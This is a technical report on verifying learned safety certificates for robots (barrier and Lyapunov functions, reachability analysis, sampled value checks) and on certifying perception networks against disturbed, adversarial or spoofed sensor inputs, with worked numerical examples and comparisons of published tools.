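The extra caution is tolerable for moderate risks, but a mission of 100 steps with 90% safety limits the risk to about 0.1% per step. At that level, if the standard deviation is 1 cm, the extra caution increases the margin from 3 cm to more than 30 cm. The Freedman bound is similarly robust because it holds for any distribution within its limits on variance and the size of any single drop, even if the distribution changes during the mission.

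A different set contains all distributions close to the learned one. Closeness is usually measured by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in outcomes that turns one distribution into the other. The network that underestimated fast walkers is 0.054 m/s from the true distribution. Allowing for all distributions within that distance raises the CVaR by the distance divided by the risk level, because in the worst case the whole shift falls on the worst outcomes. At a level of 5%, the network's CVaR rises from 0.48 to 1.56 m/s, which covers the true 1.2 m/s. At 1%, it rises from 0.8 to 6.2 m/s, faster than anyone walks. If the designer adds the assumption that nobody exceeds 2 m/s, the CVaR at 1% becomes exactly 2 m/s, which is the worst-case margin that the probabilities were meant to avoid.

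The reply therefore succeeds only in part, because it replaces an exact distribution with a much weaker assumption but someone still has to justify the variance or the distance. Estimating either from data requires recordings that resemble the place where the robot will work. Conformal methods, which set a margin from past errors, have the same requirement. If people sometimes run in that place but nobody ran in a hundred recorded encounters, both estimates will be too small.

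## Can a learned barrier or Lyapunov function be formally verified?

A barrier or Lyapunov condition has to hold at every state in a region, but even a million training samples may include none of the states where a learned certificate is wrong. Verification software computes bounds that hold over whole regions. For small networks and robots with two to six state variables, this now often takes seconds or minutes, but it requires explicit equations of motion for the robot.

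### Why a low training loss proves nothing

To train a certificate, designers turn its conditions into penalties. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a Lyapunov network V by minimising

L = (1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(x_i)) + max(0, V'(x_i))] + V(0)²,

where the sum runs over N sampled states and V' is the rate of change of V along the robot's motion. Every true Lyapunov function has a loss of zero, but the converse is false. A network that outputs zero everywhere also has a loss of zero, and it proves nothing about stability.

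A V that looks sensible can still violate the condition where nobody sampled. Suppose a robot has six state variables and the condition fails in a box that spans 10% of the range of each. The box takes up one millionth of the volume, so there is a 37% chance that a million uniform samples all miss it. Even if one lands there, it hardly changes the average. However, the robot does not visit states uniformly, and its controller may steer it into that box every day.

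Many learned barrier functions are supported only by evidence from sampled states. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) train one with a loss summed over sampled states, and note that such training scales well but gives up correctness guarantees.

### Training against counterexamples

Chang and colleagues combine training with a search for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. They start with a linear controller that works near the target and a randomly initialised V. A learner adjusts both to reduce the loss on 500 or 1,000 sampled states. A second program, the falsifier, then searches the whole region for a state where V is not positive or does not decrease. If the falsifier finds one, the learner adds it to the training set and trains again. If the falsifier proves that none exists, the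 loop ends, and V is a Lyapunov function on the searched region.

The proof depends only on the last search, so it doesn't matter how the network was trained or how good the earlier counterexamples were. But the loop may never end, for example if the network is too small or the region contains states from which the robot cannot recover.

The falsifier is dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over real numbers. It returns either a proof that no violation exists or a state that violates a slightly loosened version of the conditions. Some of these states therefore satisfy the original conditions, but they only add harmless training data. This method enlarged the region from which the controller provably reaches the target by 300% to 600% compared with the linear controller. The search took less than a tenth of the total time in all four test problems, but it took about 760 times longer for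 a two-link balancing arm than for a single pendulum.

These proofs have two gaps. First, the search leaves out a small ball around the target, with a radius of 0.1 or 0.2 in the units of the state, to avoid numerical trouble. The proof therefore shows that V decreases only until the robot is close to the target, and the region inside the ball needs a separate argument, such as a linear analysis. Second, in two of the four problems, including the two-link arm, Chang and colleagues loosened the conditions slightly because the solver had numerical difficulties.

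### Solvers that cover every case

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe verification as the question of whether any input in a given region produces an output in a given forbidden set. Exact methods answer this question without approximating the network. This is easiest for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, y) for input y, so each unit is either off (output zero) or on (output equal to input).

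A mixed-integer solver represents each ReLU unit with a variable b that is 0 or 1. If the unit's input y lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints on its output z are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ ub, z ≤ y − l(1 − b).

The constraints force z = y when b = 1 and z = 0 when b = 0. The rest of the network is linear, so the solver only has to search the units' on/off combinations. A hundred undecided units have about 10³⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them in large groups, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

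A barrier condition is harder to verify than a property of the network's output because it multiplies the network's gradient by the robot's dynamics. A ReLU network's gradient is constant as long as no unit switches between active and inactive. Smooth units such as tanh, and dynamics with sines and cosines, require a solver that can handle nonlinear formulas, such as dReal. Chang and colleagues use tanh because they need the Lyapunov function V to be differentiable everywhere.

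### Bounds on whole regions, with an example

Instead of considering every case, software can carry ranges through the network. Take the barrier function h(x) = 1 − |x|, whose safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, and a robot that returns to the centre according to x' = −x. Two ReLU units represent h exactly:

h(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

With a decay rate of 1, the barrier condition is h' + h ≥ 0. It holds because h' = |x| and h' + h = 1 for every x except 0, where h has a kink. The table shows the results of checking this condition with plain interval arithmetic, first on the whole interval and then on each half.

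| Quantity | x from −1 to 1 | x from −1 to 0 | x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(−x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| h | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Slope of h | −1 to 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x' = −x | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| h' = slope × x' | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| h' + h | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

On the whole interval, the lower bound is −2, so the check fails even though the condition holds. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the rows as independent. For h to be −1, both units would have to output 1, which requires x to be 1 and −1 at once. On each half of the interval, one unit is always on and the other always off, so the slope is known and the lower bound is 0, just enough for the check to pass.

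Linear bound propagation gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic because it encloses each quantity between two linear functions of x instead of two numbers. For a ReLU unit whose input y has bounds l < 0 < u, the upper line is u(y − l)/(u − l), and the lower line can be zero. On the right half, the method gives h = 1 − x and h' = x, so x cancels in h + h' and the result is exactly 1. On the whole interval, the method improves the lower bound only from −2 to −1, because the slope of h is still unknown.

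The barrier theorem assumes a smooth h, but h has no derivative at x = 0. The kink causes no problem in this example because the robot doesn't move at x = 0, so h', the rate of change of h over time, is zero for any slope between −1 and 1. In general, a verifier has to account for all the slopes between those on the two sides, but splitting exactly at the kink checks only the two extremes. If the robot can choose its command, the two sides may require different commands. Each side then passes the check even though no single command works at the kink.

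Branch and bound automates the splitting. The software computes a lower bound for each piece of the region and marks the piece as verified if the bound is at least zero. If it finds a state that violates the condition, the certificate is wrong and the search ends. Otherwise it splits the piece and repeats. The splits don't have to fall on the kink, because the interval bound on a piece from −w to w is 1 − 3w, which is at least zero once w is at most 1/3. But if the condition holds with almost no margin somewhere, the pieces there must be very small, and with no margin the splitting may never end.

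The software can also split on whether a ReLU unit is on or off, or try to tighten its bounds before splitting. Shmuel and Katz add joint bounds on a few selected units to the usual bounds on single units. With these bounds, their solver answered 49% more questions and took 17% less time on networks that classify handwritten digits.

### How large a barrier network can be

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend linear bounds to the full barrier condition. The gradient of a network is a product of one factor per layer, and they need a linear lower bound for each product. If a is at least a_L and b is at least b_L, then (a − a_L)(b − b_L) cannot be negative, and so

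ab ≥ a_L b + a b_L − a_L b_L.

The right side is linear in a and b. The software replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation and a bound on its error, then applies the same inequality to the product of gradient and dynamics. The pieces are simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three), and a linear function over a simplex is smallest at a corner, so the software needs to check only the corners. If the check is inconclusive, it cuts the simplex across its longest edge.

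Vertovec and colleagues tested six systems with two to four state variables on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card, and verified the whole region for all six. For two networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal ran out of time on two other networks, which the new method verified in 25 and 145 seconds. The comparison doesn't include the specialised verifiers for ReLU barriers, because all the tested networks use tanh.

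The largest network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, needed only about 9,000 pieces and took 145 seconds to verify. A network with just two layers of 64 units needed three million pieces and 36 minutes, so network size was not the main obstacle. The slower case was almost certainly the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole and the only one of the six systems with four state variables.

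### Following the closed loop through time

Reachability analysis does not require a certificate. The software starts with a box of initial states and, for each time step, computes a set that contains every state the robot can reach at that step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the number of steps computed.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) treat the controller network and the dynamics as one long network, with a copy of both for every time step. Their program, CLIPPER, applies linear bounds to this network and splits wherever the bounds are too loose. They compared it with other tools on 12 standard problems. Four have false specifications, so the tools could only compute reachable sets for them. For the other eight, the table compares CLIPPER with CORA, an established reachability toolbox, and OvertPoly, an earlier mixed-integer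 tool.

| System | State variables | Steps | Controller's hidden layers | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 × 20 | 0.5 s | 60 s | 12 s |
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 20 | 3 × 100 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 562 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 1 × 500 | 79 s | 13 s | 3,941 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3 × 64 | 3.5 s | not solved | not supported |
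| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | 865 s | 265 s | not supported |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | 106 s | 7.4 s | not supported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 2 × 256 | not solved | not solved | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 3 × 64 | not solved | not solved | not supported |

CLIPPER certified six of the eight problems and CORA five, and none of the tools certified the quadrotor. CLIPPER is a large improvement over mixed-integer tools, but CORA was faster on three of the five problems that both solved. The two navigation rows differ only in how the controller was trained. Adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, made verification 8 times faster in CLIPPER and 36 times faster in CORA. Designers can therefore make a controller much faster to verify by training it adversarially.

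Verification takes more computation as state variables are added, because halving a piece along every axis produces 2ⁿ new pieces for n variables. Two variables give 4 pieces, four give 16 and twelve give 4,096. Branch and bound avoids splitting pieces whose bounds are already good enough, but it can't avoid this growth near the edge of the safe set, which also has more dimensions when there are more variables.

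A longer horizon takes more computation to verify because errors build up. Suppose the true set of reachable states is a square that turns by 45° at each step without growing. If the software encloses the turned shape in a new upright box at each step and continues from that box, the box becomes 1.41 times wider per step and is 32 times too wide after ten steps. CORA uses shapes that can turn with the set, which probably explains its speed on the unicycle and navigation problems. CLIPPER can instead carry linear expressions in the initial state through many steps, but it then has to bound a much larger network, with 25,000 controller units for the unicycle's 50 steps.

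A verified barrier function avoids the growth with the time horizon, because its condition involves only a single instant but guarantees safety at all later times. However, the condition must hold over an entire region, whereas reachability analysis only has to cover the states that the robot can reach from its starting box.

### What the proof covers

A successful verification proves a property of a network and a written model of the robot, over a bounded region of states. The cart-pole model assumes a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole and a frictionless track. If the real track has friction, the proof doesn't apply to it. The designer can add a bounded disturbance to the model and verify the tightened barrier condition, but this leaves less margin and so requires more splitting.

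Vertovec and colleagues check the cart-pole for pole angles of up to 30°, but their safe set limits only the cart's position. The formula they verify does not rule out the pole passing 30° while h is still positive, and nothing is known about what happens after that. A designer therefore has to confirm separately that the certified set does not reach the edge of the checked region, or that the robot cannot leave through that edge.

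Their proof accounts for input limits. The condition holds only if some command within the permitted range (±10 N for the cart-pole) is good enough. The definition Chang and colleagues use has no such limit, so if their controller commands more torque than the motor can supply, the proof fails unless the model includes the motor's limit.

All the results in the table above concern a discretised model, which assumes that the robot's velocity stays constant during each time step. The rotating actuator problem uses one-second steps, although the uncontrolled cart takes only 6.3 seconds to swing back and forth. With steps this long, the uncontrolled cart's swings grow by 41% per step in the discretised model, while the real cart's would not grow at all. CLIPPER's proof is correct for the discretised cart, but any guarantee about the real one would need a separate proof.

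Rounding errors are a smaller problem, but they can invalidate a proof. In the example with 1 − |x|, the lower bound on each half was exactly 0, so an error in the seventh digit could change the result. dReal's method guarantees that a reported proof is correct despite numerical errors. Vertovec and colleagues do not discuss rounding. Bounds from ordinary floating-point arithmetic are strictly valid only if the software rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. A designer can at least require the lower bound to exceed a small positive number.

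The model usually leaves out cameras, contact and people. Nobody can write down the equation that turns a street scene into an image, a foot's velocity changes almost instantly when it hits the ground, and a pedestrian follows no known equation. Designers can treat the pedestrian as a disturbance with a top speed, as in the earlier examples. Akinwande and colleagues analyse an emergency braking system in which a generative network replaces the real camera and produces an image from the distance to the obstacle and four small random numbers. An earlier analysis had left 3,868 of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, some of them with a simple braking-distance argument that does not involve the network. The proofs cover every image the generative network can produce from the permitted numbers, but not the effects of a wet lens or low sun. Bounds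 on a network's response to changed images can cover some of these cases.

Someone also has to specify which states are unsafe. For rules that are hard to write down, such as "no tailgating", Yang and Sibai use a second network to infer the unsafe states from those that human or automated experts avoided. A verifier could prove that the barrier is consistent with the second network's classifications, but not that those classifications correctly identify tailgating.

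For the learned-risk controllers in this report, these limits suggest verifying the barrier function but not the perception network. The robot that approaches a person has only two important variables, distance and speed, so a barrier function for it is easy to verify even if its shape is learned. The proof can leave out the perception network if the barrier condition includes a margin for the network's error, as the measurement-robust condition does.

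### Checking a value function by sampling

A learned safety value, such as how close the system comes to failure under the best possible control, is most useful for systems with many state variables, where exact verification is usually infeasible. DeepReach, a well-known method, trains a network to satisfy the differential equation for this value. Lunardi and colleagues point out that such methods produce only approximate safe sets, with no formal guarantee.

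Sampling can provide a statistical one. Albert Lin and Somil Bansal developed checks of this kind for learned reachability in the early 2020s. A simple version draws new random states that the network rates as safe, simulates the resulting controller from each of them, and counts the failures. If N independent runs all succeed, then with confidence 1 − β at most a share ε of the rated-safe states leads to failure, where

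(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

For a share of 0.1% and a confidence of 99.9999%, this takes 13,809 successful runs. The number doesn't depend on how many state variables the robot has or how large the network is, which is a major advantage of the method. If some runs fail, the designer can raise the value a state needs to count as safe and repeat the test with new samples. Reusing the old samples would make the result look better than it is, unless the statistical method accounts for the reuse, as conformal calibration does.

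Unlike a low training loss, this test uses samples that weren't used to train the network, and it gives a count with a known confidence. It still wouldn't find the faulty box from the beginning of this section, which takes up only a millionth of the volume. The result also depends on the simulator's accuracy and covers only the length of the simulated runs.

### Barrier certificates learned from trajectories

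If nobody has a model of the robot, recorded trajectories can take its place. Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, consider systems with random disturbances whose equations are unknown, and which may contain a neural-network controller. Their certificate B is high where the robot is in danger, the reverse of h. It is never negative and has to satisfy

- B ≤ η at every starting state,
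- B ≥ 1 at every unsafe state,
- E[B(next state)] ≤ B(current state) + c at every state, for some available command.

The probability of entering the unsafe region within T steps is then at most η + cT. This follows from Ville's inequality, because B plus c times the number of remaining steps is never expected to grow. With η = 0.01 and c = 0.0005, for example, the robot stays safe for 100 steps with probability at least 94%.

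Computing the expected value in the last condition normally requires a model. Schön and colleagues instead estimate it from data with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. The estimate is essentially a weighted combination of the values of B that followed similar states in the data. They then require the condition to hold for every probability law within a set distance of the estimate. A designer can increase this distance to allow for behaviour that differs from the data, but this weakens the bound or leaves no certificate at all.

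B is a sum of sine and cosine waves, chosen so that the conditions also hold between the recorded states. Bounds on how much such a sum can vary between grid points reduce the infinitely many conditions to a finite linear program, which standard software can solve.

The method needs no equations for the dynamics and no known limit on how fast they change. Because data alone can't support a claim about every state, Schön and colleagues assume that the unknown dynamics belong to a class of functions that the kernel determines. This assumption is flexible but hard to test. For example, if a floor has one icy patch that no recorded trajectory crosses, a smooth kernel will predict normal grip there.

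### Using a learned safe set without trusting it completely

Predictive controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step, then plan again. The classical way to keep them safe is to require every plan to end in a control invariant set, so that a new plan always exists. A learned set is almost never exactly invariant, even if it contains only safe states.

A robot that can brake at 1 m/s² is driving towards a wall at 0.5 m/s. At 12.5 cm from the wall, it can just stop in time. If a learned set includes this state but wrongly leaves out all speeds below 0.4 m/s, the robot has to leave the set to stop, even though braking is safe. A controller that must stay in the set therefore finds no valid plan.

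Lunardi and colleagues relax the requirement by defining broader classes of sets, which the robot may leave for a limited number of steps before it returns, and by requiring the planned path to pass through the set at some step instead of at the end. In one version, the controller solves several planning problems in parallel, each requiring the path to be in the set at a different step, and needs only one of them to have a solution. For each version, they prove which class of sets guarantees that a plan always exists. The paper also corrects an error in their 2024 theory.

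If no new plan exists, the robot can still abort by following its last valid plan into the learned set and stopping from there. This requires only that every state in the set allow a safe stop, which is true of the braking robot's faulty set. In simulations with a six-joint arm, these controllers violated fewer constraints than earlier methods, with similar accuracy and computing time. Lunardi and colleagues also ran one of them on a real arm.

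The approaches in this section guarantee quite different things:

| Approach | What a successful check guarantees | For how long | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified barrier function | From every state in the certified set, some permitted command keeps the robot in it | All time | Correct model and state; the robot cannot leave the checked region |
| Closed-loop reachability | No start in the given box leads to an unsafe state | A fixed number of steps | Correct model, including its time steps |
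| Sampled value function | With high confidence, only a small share of the rated-safe states leads to failure | The length of the simulation | Correct simulator; the robot's states resemble the samples |
| Kernel barrier certificate | Every start in the given set stays safe with at least a stated probability | A fixed number of steps | Dynamics that suit the kernel; a large enough allowance for error |
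| Predictive control with a learned set | The robot always has a safe plan or can stop safely | All time | Correct model; every state in the set allows a safe stop |

The last guarantee is as strong as the first only if its assumption about the set is true, and nobody can check every state in a large learned set. Sampling can support the assumption. If the arm stops safely from 13,809 random states in the set, probably at most 0.1% of the set's volume is faulty. But a predictive controller's fastest plans tend to run along the edge of the set, where the network is most likely to be wrong, so the arm may encounter faulty states much more often than random sampling suggests.

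## How far can a risk estimator be certified against disturbed or hostile inputs?

A verified barrier function still needs a margin for the perception network's error. In a camera network, a tiny change in the image can change this error sharply. An attacker who knows the network's weights may be able to compute a faint pattern that, when added to the image, makes the network estimate that a person 1 m away is 3 m away. Robustness certification proves that no input change within a stated size can move the estimate by more than some amount ε, which the controller can then include in its error margin.

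### From a certified bound to a speed limit

Take the robot that approaches a standing person and must stay 0.5 m away. The network estimates a distance of 2 m from the image it receives, which an attacker may have altered slightly. Suppose a verifier proves that the estimate for the unaltered image, whatever that image was, lies within ε = 0.15 m of this value. Suppose also that the network is never wrong by more than e = 0.1 m on unaltered images. The person is then at least 1.75 m away, and the filter can enforce

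v ≤ d̂ − ε − e − 0.5.

This limits the robot to 1.25 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. If the estimates are exact and the bounds stay the same, the robot stops 0.75 m from the person. Each additional 10 cm of ε lowers the speed limit by 10 cm/s and makes the robot stop 10 cm farther away. At ε = 1.4 m, the robot can't move towards a person who is 2 m away.

Certification supplies only ε, the bound on how much the estimate can change when the input is disturbed, and not the estimate's error e. A network that returns 5 m for every image has a perfect certificate, with ε = 0, because changing the image never affects its output. If the designer took this certificate as proof of accuracy and set e to zero, the filter would allow the robot to move at 4.5 m/s until it collided.

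In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) build a safety filter that uses both terms. Their software computes the certified bound for each new image while the robot runs. They assume the accuracy bound e and expect a designer to establish it by calibration after training.

### Lipschitz bounds

The simplest certificate is a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how steeply the estimate can change anywhere:

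|d̂(y) − d̂(y')| ≤ K‖y − y'‖,

where ‖y − y'‖ is the Euclidean length of the difference between two images. A change of length r then moves the estimate by at most ε = Kr. For a ReLU network, the product of the norms of its weight matrices is a valid K, because a ReLU unit never enlarges a difference. This product is usually far too high. Ten layers with a norm of 2 give K = 1,024, though hardly any image change would grow by the maximum factor in every layer. Designers can also limit the norms during training.

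High resolution makes such bounds much harder to use. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and each of 128 pixels changes by 0.021, the Euclidean length of the change is 0.021 × √128, or 0.24. With a million pixels, the length is 21. To keep ε at 0.2 m, K must be at most 0.84 m for the 128-pixel image and 0.0095 m for the million-pixel image.

But an estimator has to respond when a person really moves. Suppose the images of a person at 1 m and at 2 m differ by a length of 0.4. An accurate estimator's output changes by 1 m between them, so K is at least 2.5 m. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can turn either image into the one halfway between them, so any estimator, however it is trained or certified, is wrong by at least 0.5 m in one of the two cases.

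A global Lipschitz constant also applies the worst-case sensitivity everywhere. In one example by Rober and colleagues, a robot on a line must stay between −1 and 1 and calculates its position from a sensor reading. An error of 0.1 in the reading shifts the calculated position by about 0.4 near the lower limit but only 0.02 near the upper one. With a global constant, the robot needs the larger margin at both limits. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) concludes that local Lipschitz continuity is crucial for tight certificates.

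### Bounds around the current image

Linear bound propagation can compute a local bound for the image that has just arrived. It takes the set of all images that differ from this one by at most r in each pixel, passes the set through the network, and obtains an interval that contains the estimate for every image in the set.

Rober and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centre line. A network estimates its position and heading from images of 8 × 16 pixels. Changes of at most 0.021 per pixel were enough to steer the unprotected aircraft off the runway. GUARDIAN's filter adds the accuracy bound to the certified interval and uses a precomputed safety value to check the proposed command against every state in the resulting set. If the command fails for any of these states, the filter replaces it with the command that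 has the best worst case. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the images.

At one point in this test, the set of possible positions extended past the edge of the runway. The proof still held because the true position was on the runway and a full right turn moved every possible position in a safe direction. The theorem requires such a common safe direction, and there would be none if the set covered both edges, since a turn away from one edge would head toward the other. The software has to check this requirement at runtime because the size of the set depends on the image. For the robot that approaches a person, backing away is a common safe direction unless the set of possible states includes somebody behind it.

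This is less restrictive than requiring a command that satisfies a tightened barrier condition. In the example with the robot on a line, Rober and colleagues doubled the error in the reading to 0.2. The measurement-robust filter of Dean and colleagues then had no solution, while GUARDIAN kept the robot within its limits. So far, the guarantee covers only systems that have a single input or can be separated into single-input parts.

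One step of the runway example took 0.032 seconds of the 0.1-second control period on a desktop processor. A position estimator that used distances to four landmarks took 0.004 seconds. Both networks have very few inputs. Akinwande and colleagues note that graphics cards let bound propagation scale to large single networks, but the bounds tend to loosen as a network gets deeper. A loose bound slows the robot even if it is computed in time.

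### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for a network of any size because it needs only the network's outputs. The software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and takes the most frequent answer. Suppose the network decides whether a person is nearer than 2 m, and let p be the probability of the more frequent answer. If an attacker changes the image by a Euclidean length r, this probability can fall at most to

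Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no larger radius can be certified from p alone. In practice, the software must estimate p from a finite number of copies. The table gives the best case, in which all copies produce the same answer, for σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence. The times are calculated for a network that processes one copy per millisecond.

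| Noisy copies | p is at least | Certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 | 0.1 s |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 1 s |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 | 10 s |

Processing many copies at once shortens these times, but *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still calls the time for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. At 20 decisions a second, a 99.9% confidence level per certificate allows one false certificate every 50 seconds on average. Raising the level to 99.9999% lengthens the average interval to about 14 hours and reduces the radius for 1,000 copies only from 0.62 to 0.55.

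Distance varies continuously, so the software can't rely on a most frequent answer and needs another way to summarize the noisy estimates. In 2020, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed the median. By the same argument as for p, the median for the unaltered image lies between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the noisy estimates for the received image. For r = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, these are the 34th and 66th percentiles. If the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, ε is 0.08 m.

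The mean gives a much weaker bound if nothing else is known about the estimates, because a few extreme values can move it. If the network can return any value from 0 to 10 m and the mean is 2 m, the mean for the unaltered image could be anywhere from 1.07 to 3.29 m. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) uses variances and gradients to tighten such certificates. It also centres the certificate on the smoothed model's own prediction, which suits a controller that has the prediction but not the true distance. On a test with rotated handwritten digits, gradient information made the certificates significantly tighter than the previous best method's. Whether this carries over to distances in street scenes is an open question.

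More noise increases the certified radius, but it can also hide a distant person. The smoothed estimator therefore has its own accuracy error e, and a designer can't reuse the original network's value.

### Proving accuracy for objects of known shape

Geometry provides an image equation from which to derive e for a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or a runway marking, but no such equation is known for an arbitrary street scene. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) calculates the image of such an object from the camera's position and angle. It uses this calculation to train a network that estimates the camera's pose and to prove a bound on the network's error, including for images outside the training data. The bound holds only if the object is fully visible, poses with identical images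 lie close together, and the number of wrong pixels stays within a limit.

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) does not use a trained estimator. It divides the possible poses into boxes and calculates in advance which pixels the sign could cover from anywhere in each box. When an image arrives, the software discards the boxes that could not have produced it and uses the positions of the sign's corners to narrow down the rest. The resulting set of poses must contain the true one.

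In a test with 138 real images of a vehicle sign, the set of possible poses contained the true pose every time. The method allowed 1% of the pixels (3,072) to be completely wrong, as long as the edges of the sign remained visible. Ladner and colleagues based this limit on experience with the camera rather than on physical laws.

On the raw images, the final set took up 5.5% of the original volume. A pose has six dimensions, so if all six had shrunk equally, each would still span 62% of its original range. The distance to the sign, originally between 0.5 and 1.5 m, would still be uncertain by about 0.6 m. The calculation took 3.4 seconds per image. A robot can correct an old result for its own travel, but a person walking at 1 m/s covers 3.4 m in that time. Ladner and colleagues expect a faster implementation to make real-time use feasible.

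### Disturbances that pixel limits describe badly

A limit on the change in each pixel suits a faint adversarial pattern. Most physical disturbances change the data in other ways and need a different kind of limit:

| Disturbance | Effect on the data | More suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Camera shake, moving objects | Edges move, so some pixels change completely | Range of angles and shifts |
| Fog, glare | Contrast falls and brightness rises | Range of densities or brightness, with a model of the light |
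| Printed patch, dirt on the lens | A few pixels change completely | Number or area of changed pixels |
| Lidar spoofing | False points appear or real ones vanish | Number of falsified sensors |

If a black edge moves by one pixel against a white wall, the pixels along the edge change by the full brightness range. A per-pixel limit wide enough to include this shift also includes every possible image, so it can't support a useful guarantee. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) therefore describes how objects move in the image. For a two-link arm, it splits the image into the two links and expresses each link's rotation and shift in terms of the joint angles. If the angles stay within a range of a few degrees, the software can bound every pixel as a linear function of them, and then bound the controller's command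 and the arm's next state. The paper tests this on simple simulated systems, such as this arm and a cart that balances a pole.

Uniform changes in brightness and contrast fit the same scheme, with two parameters for the whole image. Fog is harder because it hides distant objects more than near ones, so its effect on a pixel depends on the distance the network is trying to estimate.

In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed defending against patches by classifying many narrow strips of the image separately and taking a vote. A patch m pixels wide touches at most m + s − 1 strips of width s. With one 20-pixel strip starting at each of 640 columns, a 40-pixel patch can affect only 59 strips, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 118 votes. This works for a question about the whole image, but it is less suitable for estimating the distance to a person, since most strips may not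 contain the person.

### Replacing the camera with a model

These certificates bound the error at one instant. To verify the whole loop of camera, controller and robot, researchers also need a model of the camera's images. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established mathematical method covers the wide range of real-world images, so one approach is to train a generator network like the one in the earlier emergency braking example.

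*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) joins an image generator to the controller of an aircraft on a taxiway. The combined network has only a few inputs, which makes ordinary reachability analysis possible. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces the error that accumulates in this analysis by treating several control steps as one larger network, and applies the method to an emergency braking system.

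Such a proof is only as good as the generator, so Katz and colleagues measure recall, or how well the generator captures the plausible images. Even high recall may leave a dangerous gap, because a generator that reproduces 95% of the test images could miss exactly those with low sun.

Widening the range of the generator's random inputs may cover more real images, but it also admits impossible ones and loosens the bounds. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes this to conflicting goals, since designers add these inputs to make images diverse, but verification needs a tight set of physically realistic images. A deterministic model avoids the random inputs, but verification must then separately account for differences between the model's image and the real one. A geometric model needs no such training, though Estornell and colleagues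 still have to specify each object and how it moves.

### False sensor readings and needless stops

An attacker who fully controls a sensor can make its readings wrong by any amount, so no finite ε covers the error and the robot needs redundant sensors. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) consider a drone with eight readings, two for position and two for velocity along each of two axes. An attacker may falsify one of the eight. The software leaves out each reading in turn and tests whether the other seven fit the drone's recent motion within a noise limit. Each group of seven that fits yields a set of possible states, and the command must satisfy the barrier condition for every state in these sets.

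In a test on a real drone, an ordinary safety filter, which treats the measured position as correct, failed to keep the drone inside its permitted square under three of four kinds of false position reading. With the secure filter, the drone returned to the square and resumed its flight. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the second set of readings was a copy of the first and the genuine readings therefore agreed perfectly.

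The theorem also assumes that a command satisfying all the conditions always exists, which Tan and colleagues say is hard to verify. If none exists, their drone gets a zero-velocity command. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) develops the approach for nonlinear systems, but its filter takes effect only after collecting several steps of data, so the robot needs other protection at startup.

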